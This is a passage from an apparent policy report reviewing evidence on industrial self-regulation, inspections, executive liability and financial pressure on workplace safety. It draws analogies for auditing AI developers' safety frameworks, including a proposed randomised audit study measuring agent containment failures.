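### Whether the instrument works

The instrument had to affect accidents only through membership. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran chose the share of a company's toxic emissions that came from a group of hazardous air pollutants. Federal rules required companies to install strict controls on these pollutants. A company with a high share would have to do much of the code's pollution work whether or not it joined, so it could get the good publicity of membership with less extra work.

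The economists gave three reasons to think this share did not affect accidents directly. Pollution controls burn or absorb gases before they leave the plant, which is different from fitting machine guards or preventing a build-up of pressure. Separate agencies enforce the pollution and workplace safety rules. And if a plant reduced its workers' exposure to toxic chemicals, most of the health benefits would come years later rather than as fewer sudden deaths or hospital stays.

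These arguments are reasonable, but they don't rule out several possible links between pollution and accidents. Engineers who install pollution controls may also find leaks or worn valves. A company might pay for the controls out of its safety budget. Hazardous pollutants may come from processes more likely to explode, although the study tried to account for this by including the toxicity of each plant's emissions.

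A simplified calculation shows how much such a link could matter. Suppose companies with a high share of these pollutants are 20 percentage points more likely to join, and joining prevents one accident per 100 plants a year. Plants at high-share companies should then have 0.2 fewer accidents per 100, and dividing that by the 0.20 difference in membership gives the correct estimate of one accident prevented. But if the engineers' extra inspections prevent another 0.4 accidents, the difference becomes 0.6 and the estimate rises to three. If the chemicals instead cause 0.4 more accidents, high-share plants have 0.2 more accidents than other plants, and the code appears to cause one accident per 100 plants rather than prevent one.

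In general, where τ is the true effect of the code, d is the instrument's direct effect on accidents and π is its effect on the chance of joining:

estimate = τ + d/π.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a more complicated model, but it has the same problem. When the instrument has only a small effect on membership, even a small direct effect on accidents causes a large error in the estimate.

Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010. They found no reduction in accidents among members, and the pollutant share did not significantly predict who joined. The 2017 appendix to a later version of their study, Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, reports that a high share made companies significantly less likely to join, the opposite of what Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found. Li and colleagues had expected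 this because they thought companies already paying for pollution controls would not want the extra cost of a voluntary programme.

Both explanations sound plausible, which is worrying because an instrument is more convincing when researchers understand why it changes people's decisions. The reversal could have an innocent cause, since the studies cover different years and companies' reasons for joining may have changed. The two studies may also have measured different things, because the pollutant shares in the 2014 version vary so widely that some must be far above 100%.

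The gap between 2.99 and 0.66 therefore reflects how dangerous members' plants were in ways the researchers could not measure. The matching estimate of 0.66 is too low if members' plants were more dangerous in these ways, perhaps because they ran riskier reactions, and too high if members had more careful managers. The instrumental variable is supposed to correct for these differences, but the correction is large and depends on a doubtful assumption. A modest benefit in the early years is believable, but a 69% reduction is not well supported.

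Any early benefit from the code could have faded. Li and colleagues suggest that other companies may have caught up with members, and that by 2002 the association recognised that regulation had caught up with its code. For example, a federal process-safety standard took effect for both members and non-members in the 1990s. If the code taught the whole industry better practices, comparing members with non-members would also understate its benefit.

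### What certification added

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether mandatory certification made members safer. They compared the change in accidents after 2005 at members' plants with the change at other chemical plants, using 1,460 plants owned by 956 firms. There were only 150 accidents in 16 years.

| | Accidents a year, 1995–2004 | Accidents a year, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' plants | 3.2 | 3.8 |
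| Other plants | 5.9 | 6.0 |

Certification was followed by an estimated 0.09 more accidents per 100 plants a year, after adjustment for inspections, penalties and fixed differences between plants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 fewer to 0.62 more. Members averaged 0.81 accidents per 100 plants a year over the whole period, so the study can't rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

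Li and colleagues concluded that certification put no extra pressure on members to improve safety, but their result was too imprecise to support that conclusion. They also treated every member as certified from 2005, although members had until the end of 2007 to get certified, so any benefit would look smaller than it was. The association had approved the requirement in 2002, so some plants may have improved while preparing for it. The Danish study of certified workplaces has the same problem.

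Despite repeated calls and emails, the association refused to tell the researchers which companies were members from 2002 to 2004. The researchers therefore assumed that companies listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout.

Li and colleagues measured what certification added for companies that already had a programme, whereas most studies of certified safety systems compare firms that have a certified system with firms that don't. A legislator deciding whether to require audits of existing AI frameworks needs to know that added effect, but the study's 150 accidents were too few to give a clear estimate.

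### Why a code might prevent accidents but not pollution

If the early code did reduce accidents but not pollution, the most likely reason is that accidents do more harm to the company itself. An explosion can kill its workers, destroy its equipment and raise its insurance costs. Pollution mostly harms people outside the plant, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that several of the reported pollutants were unregulated, so cutting them did not necessarily save the company money.

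Suppose a better alarm costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected damage, $2 million of which would fall on the company. The company gains $1 million by buying it. Now suppose a filter also costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of expected damage, but only $200,000 of that would fall on the company. The company loses $800,000 by installing it. A reminder in a code can lead managers to buy the alarm, but they need some other reason to install the filter.

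Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the costs of improvement also differ, because a company can often prevent accidents by getting senior managers to pay more attention to safety, while cutting pollution usually requires new equipment. Responsible Care may have helped focus managers' attention on safety. Chief executives signed their companies' reports, plants audited themselves, and at quarterly meetings executives from leading companies put pressure on those that were falling behind.

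The economists offered this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. Outside checks may also matter more where a company has little to gain from keeping its promises. Li and colleagues cite a study that found emissions fell at members' plants, relative to other plants, after certification became mandatory, but their own study found no such improvement in accidents.

By the same reasoning, AI developers have their own reason to protect their model weights from theft, because the weights are expensive to produce. But if someone used a model to make a biological weapon, its developer would suffer only part of the harm. A voluntary framework is therefore more likely to work against theft than against misuse, unless the law or customers make developers pay for harm to others.

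### When outsiders can enforce the promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies follow through on such promises, using data on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these plants had committed to police their own compliance. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

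The finding about poor compliers is a bad sign for mandates, which are meant to reach careless firms. But plants that volunteered without being threatened may already have been keener to comply, so their better results don't prove that threats are counterproductive. The study also concerns compliance with pollution rules rather than accident prevention.

The American nuclear industry has a stronger system of self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman, quoted by Barnett and King, said that each operator was "a hostage of each other licensee", because an accident at any plant would affect them all.

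INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect plants. The industry's mutual insurer requires operators to belong to INPO and considers its ratings when setting premiums, so a poor inspection can raise an operator's premiums. According to King and Lenox, INPO had also twice given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

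Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed book about INPO, judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. That judgement is hard to test statistically because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Federal oversight also tightened after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from INPO.

Major nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether INPO has made reactors safer. If a country had 100 reactors, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a meltdown in any year, it would have a 22% chance of going 15 years without a meltdown (0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22), even if INPO had no effect. The case for INPO rests mainly on how its inspections work and on the penalties behind them.

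Because there are few frontier AI developers, they might find it easier to monitor one another, as nuclear operators do. But King and Lenox note that regulation limited competition between nuclear operators. AI developers compete fiercely and may not want rivals' engineers inspecting their systems. The penalties are also weaker, since a large developer could afford California's fines far more easily than a shutdown.

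## Legal liability and randomly assigned inspections

Studies of ordinary workplaces have the kind of comparison group that INPO lacks. A court ruling, a lottery and a numerical cutoff each put some American firms under more outside pressure than similar firms, for reasons largely beyond the firms' control. These studies come closer to isolating a cause than comparisons of firms that chose whether to adopt a programme.

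### A court ruling on executives' duties

Company directors have long owed shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act loyally and with reasonable care. On January 27, 2009, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in *Gantler v. Stephens* that executives who don't sit on the board owe the same duties, which had been unclear until then. The case was about the failed sale of a financial company, not workplace safety, so firms' injury records did not cause the change.

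The ruling applied to companies incorporated in Delaware, wherever they operated, so two factories in the same industry could face different rules only because their owners had registered in different states. Shareholders can sue executives when poor oversight costs the company money, which gave executives a reason to care about safety. For example, after an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy mine in 2010, shareholders sued the chief compliance officer, among others.

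*Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021, revised 2024) compared changes in workplace injury rates between 2006 and 2011. It matched workplaces of firms incorporated in Delaware with similar workplaces in the same industry whose owners had incorporated elsewhere.

After the ruling, Delaware firms' injury rate fell by 0.64 per 200,000 hours worked relative to the other firms, or about 8% of the average rate of 8.1. The rate of severe injuries (those that led to time off, restricted work or a job transfer) fell by 0.62, or about 11%. Firms can't have achieved this just by reclassifying severe injuries as minor ones, because the total fell too. They could have left injuries out of their records, but shareholders can also sue executives for misrepresenting a company's safety record.

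The injury rate fell most, by 0.84, at Delaware firms where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board. It barely changed at firms where at least one did, as one would expect, since executives on the board already owed these duties.

The timing is less clear. The gap became statistically significant in 2010, the year after the ruling, by which time Delaware firms' rate had fallen by 1.21 relative to the other firms' since 2006. But 0.46 of that gap had already appeared by 2008. The early gap could easily be due to chance, but it could also be the start of a trend unrelated to the ruling.

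### Liability and risk programmes together

The study also tested whether the ruling had more effect at firms that already had enterprise risk management, the company-wide system that Power criticised for following an audit trail. Shen and colleagues thought the effect could be smaller at these firms if their systems already worked well, because they would have less room to improve. But it could be larger if executives had not been enforcing the systems, because the threat of a lawsuit might make them start.

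| Change in injuries per 200,000 hours after the ruling | All injuries | Severe injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware firms without enterprise risk management | −0.72 | −0.81 |
| Extra change at Delaware firms with it | −1.03 | −1.22 |
| Total change at Delaware firms with it | −1.75 | −2.03 |

The first and third rows compare Delaware firms with non-Delaware firms of the same kind. Injuries fell more than twice as much at firms with enterprise risk management, and the extra fall was statistically significant for both measures. Among non-Delaware firms, those with enterprise risk management improved no more than those without it. One would expect this if a programme takes full effect only when someone is accountable for it.

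The firms in question had adopted enterprise risk management by the end of 2008, and the study measures only how their injury rates changed afterwards. Any benefit it had already brought would be part of their starting injury rate, so the results don't show that enterprise risk management does nothing without liability.

The court also did not decide which firms had a programme. Firms with enterprise risk management may have had better managers or more money, and might have responded more strongly to any legal threat. Money seemed to matter. On one measure of financial constraint, injuries fell by 0.94 at less constrained Delaware firms and did not fall at more constrained ones. That measure treats large firms as less constrained. If large firms were also more likely to have enterprise risk management, the results for risk management and financial constraint could partly reflect the same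 difference between firms. The study does not test the two together.

The estimates also come from a sample with a third fewer observations than the main analysis. In this sample, injuries fell by more than the overall 0.64 at Delaware firms both with and without a programme. The missing firms must therefore have responded much less, and including them could change the comparison. Shen and colleagues identified many of the programmes by searching company filings for terms such as "chief risk officer", so they measured what firms disclosed, much as SaferAI does when it scores frameworks.

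### The financial crisis as a rival explanation

The ruling came during a recession, which can reduce injuries by slowing production or by putting inexperienced people out of work. If the recession hit Delaware firms harder than others, their injuries could have fallen further even without the ruling.

Shen and colleagues reply that changes in profits, share returns and employment growth did not differ significantly between Delaware firms and others. That helps, but the test could have missed a sizeable difference. Delaware firms' annual share returns fell by an estimated 5.7 percentage points more than other firms', and a gap of 14 points would still be within the margin of error.

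Their second reply uses a rating agency's records, which run to 2014, of firms with large safety fines or major safety controversies. The share of firms with such a problem averaged 24%, and after the ruling it fell by 7.5 percentage points more at Delaware firms than at others. When the researchers left out 2008 to 2010, the difference grew to 10 points. This makes the recession a less likely explanation, although the records measure fines and controversies rather than injuries. Without those years, the injury data would have covered only one year after the ruling, 2011.

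A harder problem is that the ruling directly affected only Delaware companies, so anything else that changed for them around 2009 would look like an effect of the ruling. The study's method also tends to make margins of error too narrow when an event affects a single state. An effect of around 10% is believable, but less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

### Inspections assigned by lottery

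Safety inspectors usually choose dangerous workplaces, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones makes inspections look harmful. A before-and-after comparison has the opposite bias, because workplaces often improve anyway after a bad year. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) reports that among workplaces with severe-injury rates high enough to put them on a federal target list, the average rate fell from 19.1 to 9.5 per 100 full-time workers in four years, although inspectors had visited only 30% of them under the programme. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that even matching inspected workplaces with similar uninspected ones can give highly inaccurate results.

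California's safety regulator avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces in high-risk industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%, and the study found no effect on jobs, sales or firms' survival.

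Levine (2012) told Congress that inspected firms also had 26% lower injury compensation costs. Injuries fell by only 9.4%, so the average injury must have cost about 18% less (0.74 / 0.906 ≈ 0.82). Inspections may have been best at preventing severe injuries, or the uninspected firms may have had a few expensive claims by chance. Levine also said that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, but that claim extrapolates well beyond a sample of 818 Californian workplaces in dangerous industries.

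The federal regulator, OSHA, ran a larger lottery because it was short of inspectors. From 1999 to 2014 it listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and when a local office could not visit its whole list, software randomly picked which ones to inspect. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the programme targeted workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate.

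Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented 2.4 injuries involving time off work over five years, a reduction of 9%. They adjusted this estimate because the lottery didn't fully determine which workplaces were inspected. Within about four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces that the software picked and 28% of those it didn't. Being picked reduced these injuries by only about 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 7%.

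Johnson and colleagues also checked whether poorer record-keeping explained the result. When they left out every workplace that OSHA had ever cited for keeping poor injury records, the estimate grew slightly.

The inspection study found no sign that the threat of inspection was enough by itself to improve safety. Workplaces that were just bad enough to make OSHA's inspection list, but that the software didn't pick, improved no more than workplaces that just missed the list. But OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived, and the cutoffs were hard to predict. Managers could hardly respond to a threat they didn't know about, so this result doesn't contradict the Delaware study, in which executives could know that their duties had changed.

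### Inspections triggered by a cutoff

Li and Singleton used a regression-discontinuity design to estimate the effects of inspections, comparing workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for OSHA's main list. In one year the cutoff was 15 severe injuries per 100 full-time workers. A workplace with a rate of 15.1 is probably much like one with a rate of 14.9, but OSHA put only the first on the list.

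Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 22.4 percentage points. In the first year after the inspection period, workplaces just above the cutoff had about 0.4 fewer severe injuries per 100 workers than those just below it. If inspections caused that whole difference, each one prevented about 0.4 / 0.224, or 1.8, severe injuries per 100 workers, a reduction of roughly 20% from the rate of about eight near the cutoff.

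The main estimate is 1.8 injuries prevented, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 3.4, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Li and Singleton found no statistically significant effect on total injuries or on injuries with time off, and none a year or two later. They also found no significant average effect in manufacturing, health services or other industries taken separately. The largest estimated fall in any of these groups was 1.05, in manufacturing, which is odd given the estimate of 1.8 for all of them together. This is probably because the separate analyses mostly included workplaces further from the cutoff. The main estimate also shrank when the researchers included such workplaces.

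The checks on this method are less reassuring than they seem. In states that did not take part in the programme, crossing the same cutoff should have made no difference to injuries. Workplaces just above it had 0.28 fewer severe injuries per 100 workers than those just below, which is not far from the difference of 0.4 in participating states. The difference in non-participating states was not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to show that the method finds no effect when it should.

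Johnson and colleagues' own estimate near the cutoffs was similar, about 22%, but it used much of the same data. They suggest that inspections may help more at these workplaces than at others on the list, or that the benefit is largest in the first year.

### How the effects compare

| Study | Outside pressure | What determined who faced it | Estimated fall in injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Executives' liability | State of incorporation | 8% of all injuries, 11% of severe ones |
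| Levine and colleagues | State inspection | Random choice | 9.4% of all injuries |
| Johnson and colleagues | Federal inspection | Random choice | 9% of injuries with time off, over five years |
| Li and Singleton | Federal inspection | Injury rate just above a cutoff | About 20% of severe injuries, in one year |

The two inspection lotteries provide the strongest evidence, and both suggest that inspections reduce injuries by about 9%. Liability seems to have had a similar percentage effect, but it could prevent more injuries in total because the ruling applied to every workplace of a Delaware firm at once, while an inspection covers only one.

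These studies test the effect of outside pressure, not of safety programmes. Nobody randomly assigned programmes to firms, and the inspection studies did not record which firms had one. Inspectors mostly looked for specific hazards. In Li and Singleton's study, each inspection led to about five more citations, for problems such as bad wiring and unguarded machines, and about $6,000 more in fines. An auditor who checks whether an AI developer complied with its framework may not find comparable hazards. The closest equivalent would be an inspector visiting the developer to test whether an agent can get out of its sandbox.

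Criticism without an inspection seems to have achieved little. OSHA also sent letters to employers whose severe-injury rates were high compared with the national average, and Li and Singleton found no improvement at workplaces with rates just high enough to receive one. A public grade from a rating body might have more effect than a private letter, since customers and journalists can read it.

### A similar study of AI developers

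Laws that require audits could make a comparable study possible. Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028, and other states could adopt audit requirements that begin later. Researchers could then compare developers that have had their first audit with developers still waiting for theirs.

The laws' start dates alone probably won't provide that comparison. A company has only one state of incorporation, but a large developer can come under several states' AI laws at once. If Illinois's law reaches every large developer on the same day, there will be no uncovered ones to compare them with. A state could create a comparison group by randomly ordering the first audits, as OSHA did when it had too few inspectors. With twelve developers, for example, auditors might visit six in the first half of the year and six in the second.

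Before the draw, researchers would need to choose an outcome, such as the number of times per million runs that an agent gets past a layer of containment, and collect at least a year of data on it. They would then compare the change at the first six developers with the change at the other six before the second round began.

Six developers observed for half a year provide only three developer-years in each group. If audits reduce near misses by 9%, the formula used earlier for incident counts implies that developers would need to average about 620 near misses each per year for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 12 each per year, the study would need about 154 developer-years per group. Liability seemed to help more at firms with enterprise risk management. Testing whether audits likewise help more at developers with fuller frameworks would take about four times as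 much data, if the extra benefit were also 9%.

Researchers could get more cases by randomising within companies. If a developer had 200 internal agent projects, auditors could inspect a random 100, and researchers could compare containment failures in the inspected and uninspected projects. If engineers fixed a flaw in every project after auditors found it in one, the audits would look less useful than they were.

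Several other things could spoil either version:

- **Preparation:** developers have known about Illinois's law since July 2026, so a study that starts in 2028 could miss early improvements, as the Danish certification study may have done.
- **Better detection:** audits may put more near misses on record. Researchers would need the same automatic logging at every developer before the draw, or incidents that outsiders discover.
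- **Other changes:** a new model or a major incident could change safety at several developers at once. With only six in each group, a lottery might not balance this out.
- **Several duties at once:** Illinois's duties to publish a framework and to have an audit start on the same day, so for a developer without a framework, researchers could not separate the two effects.
- **Federal law:** Congress could override the state audit laws before enough developers had been through an audit.

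## What financial data reveal about safety at listed firms

Economists have linked listed companies' annual accounts to the injury records American regulators hold for many of their workplaces, to see whether a firm's debts, profits or management systems predict how many of its workers get hurt. A firm with money to spare can more easily afford both a risk-management programme and better machines. If having more money itself reduces injuries, a simple comparison of firms with and without programmes will overstate the programmes' effect.

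### Debt, cash and injuries

Firms pay for safety training and new equipment up front, but the benefits are spread over many years and hard to measure. A firm short of cash may therefore make safety spending one of its first cuts. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested this with records from 25,380 American workplaces owned by 2,251 listed firms between 2002 and 2009.

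Cohn and Wardlaw looked first at leverage, which is a firm's debt as a share of its assets. A rise in leverage of 22 percentage points (one standard deviation, a measure of how much firms typically differ) was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year and 6.5% more injuries that led to time off work. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, so lasting differences between workplaces can't explain the result. For comparison, inspections reduced injuries by about 9% in the two lotteries.

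The timing also supports the idea that debt comes first. Injuries rose for at least two years after debt did, but they were not linked to later debt. If accidents had been forcing firms to borrow, debt should have risen after injuries.

Firms that held more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. The link was probably a selection effect, meaning that cash-rich firms were safer for some other lasting reason.

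Cohn and Wardlaw did not consider the link with debt strong evidence of cause and effect, so they also studied three events that changed how much cash firms had for reasons unrelated to safety. In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. From August 2007 lenders largely stopped renewing loans, which hurt firms with a lot of debt falling due. The price of oil rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, which gave oil producers money they could spend on their other businesses.

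| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injury rate compared with similar workplaces | Estimated change if cash flow moved by 14.6% of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax break | Those of firms with foreign profits | About 2.4% lower | 8.7% lower |
| Credit crisis | Those of firms with much debt due | About 2.8% higher | 11.9% higher |
| Oil prices | Non-oil workplaces of oil producers | About 2.2% lower for each doubling of the price | 8.4% lower |

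The last column is an extrapolation that assumes firms spend a large windfall the same way as a small one. Foreign profits, for example, came to about 4.1% of assets at the firms with affected workplaces, which is 28% of the 14.6% in the heading. Dividing 2.4% by 0.28 gives roughly the 8.7% estimate.

Each of the three tests has a weakness. The firms in the credit-crisis test differed from their comparison group, and their injury rates were already following a different trend before the crisis. The oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces owned by 19 firms. When the researchers matched workplaces within industries, the tax result was no longer statistically significant in one of two models. But the three events affected mostly different firms, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results, and a modest effect of money on safety is plausible.

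Filer and Golbe had earlier found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt, which seems to contradict this. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the study was small, and that a firm can cut spending in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule. For example, a firm might leave workers tired without exceeding legal shift limits. Researchers who measure safety by violations could therefore get the direction of an effect wrong.

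### Busy mines and profitable airlines

Firms often have the most money when they are busiest, and busy workplaces can be dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the effects of money and work pressure at American metal mines. World prices determine what a mine earns for its metal, and no single mine controls them. It compares the prices of 16 metals with quarterly injury records over three decades.

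A higher metal price gives a mine more money for safety equipment, but it also increases the revenue lost when miners spend an hour on training or maintenance instead of digging. At the mines studied, the second effect was stronger. When a metal's price rose by 10%, miners worked about 3.3% more hours in the next quarter, and injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5%. Routine inspections also found about 1.3% more violations.

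Better reporting doesn't seem to explain the increase in injuries, because severe injuries, which are hard to leave out of the records, rose too. Inexperienced recruits don't seem to explain it either, because injuries also rose among workers who had been at the mine for more than six months.

To isolate the effect of money, Charles and colleagues looked at companies whose mines produce different metals. If the price of silver rises, a company can spend some of the proceeds at its gold mine, where digging faster has not become more profitable. A 10% increase in the prices of the metals from a company's other mines was followed by about 0.2% fewer injuries at a given mine. This effect is small, but probably only part of the extra cash reaches that mine.

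These results fit those of Cohn and Wardlaw, who also found fewer injuries when cash came from another part of the company. The results also show why profit alone is a poor guide to safety, since high profit can mean that a firm has money for safety or that it is under pressure to produce. Fast-growing revenue at an AI developer would be ambiguous in the same way.

Studies of airlines are useful because they cover serious accidents rather than everyday injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw report that Rose (1990) and Dionne and colleagues (1997) both found fewer serious accidents at airlines with higher operating margins (more profit per dollar of sales). In the 1997 study, debt seemed to matter only at airlines that owed more than they owned. Phillips and Sertsios (2013) found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more bags and had fewer on-time arrivals, but these are measures of service,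 which an airline might let slip long before it neglects maintenance.

The airline results are compatible with the mining results. The mining study followed price changes that no manager chose, whereas an airline's margin depends partly on how well its managers run it. Good managers could both raise profits and prevent crashes, even if profits themselves had no effect on safety. In that case, an insurer could still use margins to predict accidents, but giving a badly run airline more money might not make it safer.

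### Pressure to meet profit forecasts

Investors can punish a company for narrowly missing analysts' profit forecasts. When eBay fell one cent short in late 2004, its share price dropped 22%. Managers who expect to narrowly miss a forecast therefore have a strong reason to cut costs or speed up work.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found more injuries at firms that met or just beat earnings forecasts than at firms that missed or comfortably beat them. The sample covered 868 firms from 2002 to 2011, according to a summary reprinted by Metroforensics (2017). OHS Insider gives the injury rates as about one worker in 24 at firms that narrowly met forecasts and one in 27 at the others, a difference of about 12%. Caskey and Ozel report the same difference in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). After adjusting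 for other differences, they found a gap of between 5% and 15%.

Among the firms that narrowly met forecasts, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, a category that includes training and supervision, and where each employee produced more. Both patterns fit the idea that managers sacrificed safety to reach the forecast. An unexpected rush of orders could also explain the second pattern, because it would raise profits and injuries together, as at the mines.

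Narrowly meeting a forecast is an imperfect sign of pressure. Some firms do so by luck, while others cut corners under pressure and still miss. Caskey and Ozel's comparison counts those that miss as firms without pressure, so the true effect of pressure could be larger than 12%.

The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a firm's compensation costs more, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers therefore seem less willing to trade safety for profit when injuries cost the company more. This agrees with the evidence on liability and inspections.

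Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at firms that more analysts follow, particularly firms with weak internal governance. Managers at firms with more analysts were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. An analyst who asks about accidents could make a firm safer even if their forecast puts pressure on it.

### Better information inside the firm

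Managers may also neglect safety because they don't know what accidents cost. Risk & Insurance's *An Unexpected Approach to Worker Safety* (2023) cites a survey in which more than 70% of senior finance executives didn't know the financial impact of time lost to injuries.

Hope, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Information quality and workplace safety*, found lower injury rates at firms with better internal information. They inferred the quality of that information from signs such as how accurately managers forecast profits, how quickly they announced results and whether they later had to correct their accounts. They also looked at whether a firm used enterprise resource planning, which is software that combines data from across a business and is different from enterprise risk management. Risk & Insurance reports 3.3% and 4.3% fewer injuries for two of the measures.

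The effect was stronger where headquarters made more of the decisions, as one would expect if the information helps executives supervise distant sites. It was weaker at firms short of money, perhaps because they couldn't afford to fix the hazards they knew about. It was also weaker where employees had more bargaining power, according to the study's abstract, although Insurance Journal (2022) reported the opposite.

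Accurate forecasts may just be a sign of competent managers, who would also run safer workplaces. The researchers tried to rule this out using two outside events that changed the quality of firms' information, and their result held. But a good accounting system isn't essential for workplace safety. Wang, one of the researchers, told Insurance Journal that companies such as Alcoa track and reduce injuries with separate tools, which a study based on accounts would miss.

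### An unfamiliar hazard

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed economists to test whether a good safety record predicts how a firm copes with a new danger. In April 2020 American regulators told employers to log COVID infections caught at work as respiratory conditions. Recorded respiratory conditions rose from fewer than 6,000 a year to more than 200,000 in 2020, so nearly all of the 2020 cases must have been COVID.

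Cohn, Guo and Wang (2022), in *Corporations and COVID-19 in the Workplace*, compared COVID-19 infections at workplaces with injuries there from 2016 to 2019. Workplaces whose injury rate had been one standard deviation higher had 10.5% more infections, relative to the average. They compared workplaces in the same narrow industry and area, and the link was no weaker between workplaces of the same firm. A company-wide programme can't explain a difference between two sites that both have it, so the quality of management at each site probably mattered.

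A site that records injuries carefully may also record infections carefully, which could create a link between the two without any difference in safety. Cohn and colleagues therefore checked employees' complaints to the regulator about COVID precautions. Firms with worse injury records had more complaints, which makes careful record-keeping a less likely explanation.

Common measures of whether a firm was short of money did not predict COVID infections. This doesn't refute the earlier finding on debt, because spending on prevention may take longer than a few months to work, and firms may have cut other things to pay for COVID measures. Another study found more infections among residents of nursing homes with less cash available, so money may have mattered in some settings.

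The result also seems to conflict with the evidence from chemical plants, where everyday injuries did not reliably predict major accidents. A likely reason is that preventing infections, like preventing falls, depends on many people following routines every day, whereas preventing an explosion depends more on the design of the process and a few specialists who understand it. A firm's injury record may therefore predict how it handles a new hazard only if that hazard needs similar precautions.

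### Enterprise risk management and the wrong outcome

Enterprise risk management is the formal programme that investors can most easily look for in a listed company's filings, but studies of it mostly measure financial results. Hoyt and Liebenberg (2011) asked whether it made insurers more valuable. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found that American banks with stronger risk management had fewer bad loans during the financial crisis and a lower risk of extreme losses. These measures suit banks, whose main hazards are financial, but they can't show whether the same kind of programme prevents a fire at a refinery.

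Studies of ordinary companies use similar outcomes. Gao, Hsu and Liu (2025) examined 648 non-financial American firms from 2004 to 2014 in *Enterprise Risk Management, Financial Reporting and Firm Operations*. They scored each firm from 0 to 3, with one point each for a company-wide risk process, a chief risk officer and an independent risk committee on the board. Adopters scored 1.3 on average.

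Firms with enterprise risk management had more reliable accounts and steadier cash flow and share prices. Adopters' cash flow typically varied by 4.6% of assets over the next three years, compared with 5.4% at other firms. Adopters were also larger, older and more profitable, so some of this difference probably existed before they had a programme. They had almost the same debt as other firms, so debt is unlikely to explain the difference.

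Neel and Xu (2025) found that enterprise risk management discouraged firms from overinvesting and misstating their earnings when rivals were secretly misstating theirs. The study is a demanding test of whether a programme restrains managers under pressure, but its outcomes are again financial.

The summary of Gao and colleagues' work in *Risks, Volume 13, Issue 3* (2025) credits enterprise risk management with "strengthening organizational resilience". A steadier share price is very weak evidence that this resilience includes fewer accidents. An airline can steady its profits by fixing the price of next year's fuel, which has no effect on crashes, and insurance can steady a firm's cash flow after a factory fire without preventing the fire.

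Ordinary injuries also cost a large company too little to show up in its share price. Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each injury costs a firm about $99,000, though they warned that the figure depends on many assumptions. If a company worth $10 billion cut its injuries from 200 a year to 100, it would save about $10 million in the first year, or 0.1% of its value. Its share price might move by 1% in a day.

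Share prices carry some information about safety. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's injury rate was followed by a 6.1% fall in its value. Cohn and colleagues found that firms with worse injury records lost more of their share value early in the pandemic. But many other things change a share price, so investors can't infer the number of accidents from a rise or a calm year.

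Enterprise risk management may be indirectly linked to fewer injuries. Gao and colleagues found that firms that adopted it were less likely to meet or beat profit forecasts, and Caskey and Ozel found more injuries at firms that narrowly met forecasts. Perhaps managers with a risk programme feel less pressure to meet them. This is a guess, because Gao and colleagues had no injury data and did not separate firms that narrowly met forecasts from those that beat them comfortably.

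The main exception is the study of the Delaware ruling, which compared enterprise risk management with injury records and found that risk management was associated with larger improvements only where executives faced new liability. Haga, Huhtamäki and colleagues also used safety data, but to study corporate culture rather than a programme. Firms whose culture scored higher on a machine-learning measure had fewer violations and smaller fines. Violations and fines are more direct measures of safety than share prices, although Filer and Golbe's result shows that violations and injuries can give conflicting results.

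### What company accounts leave out

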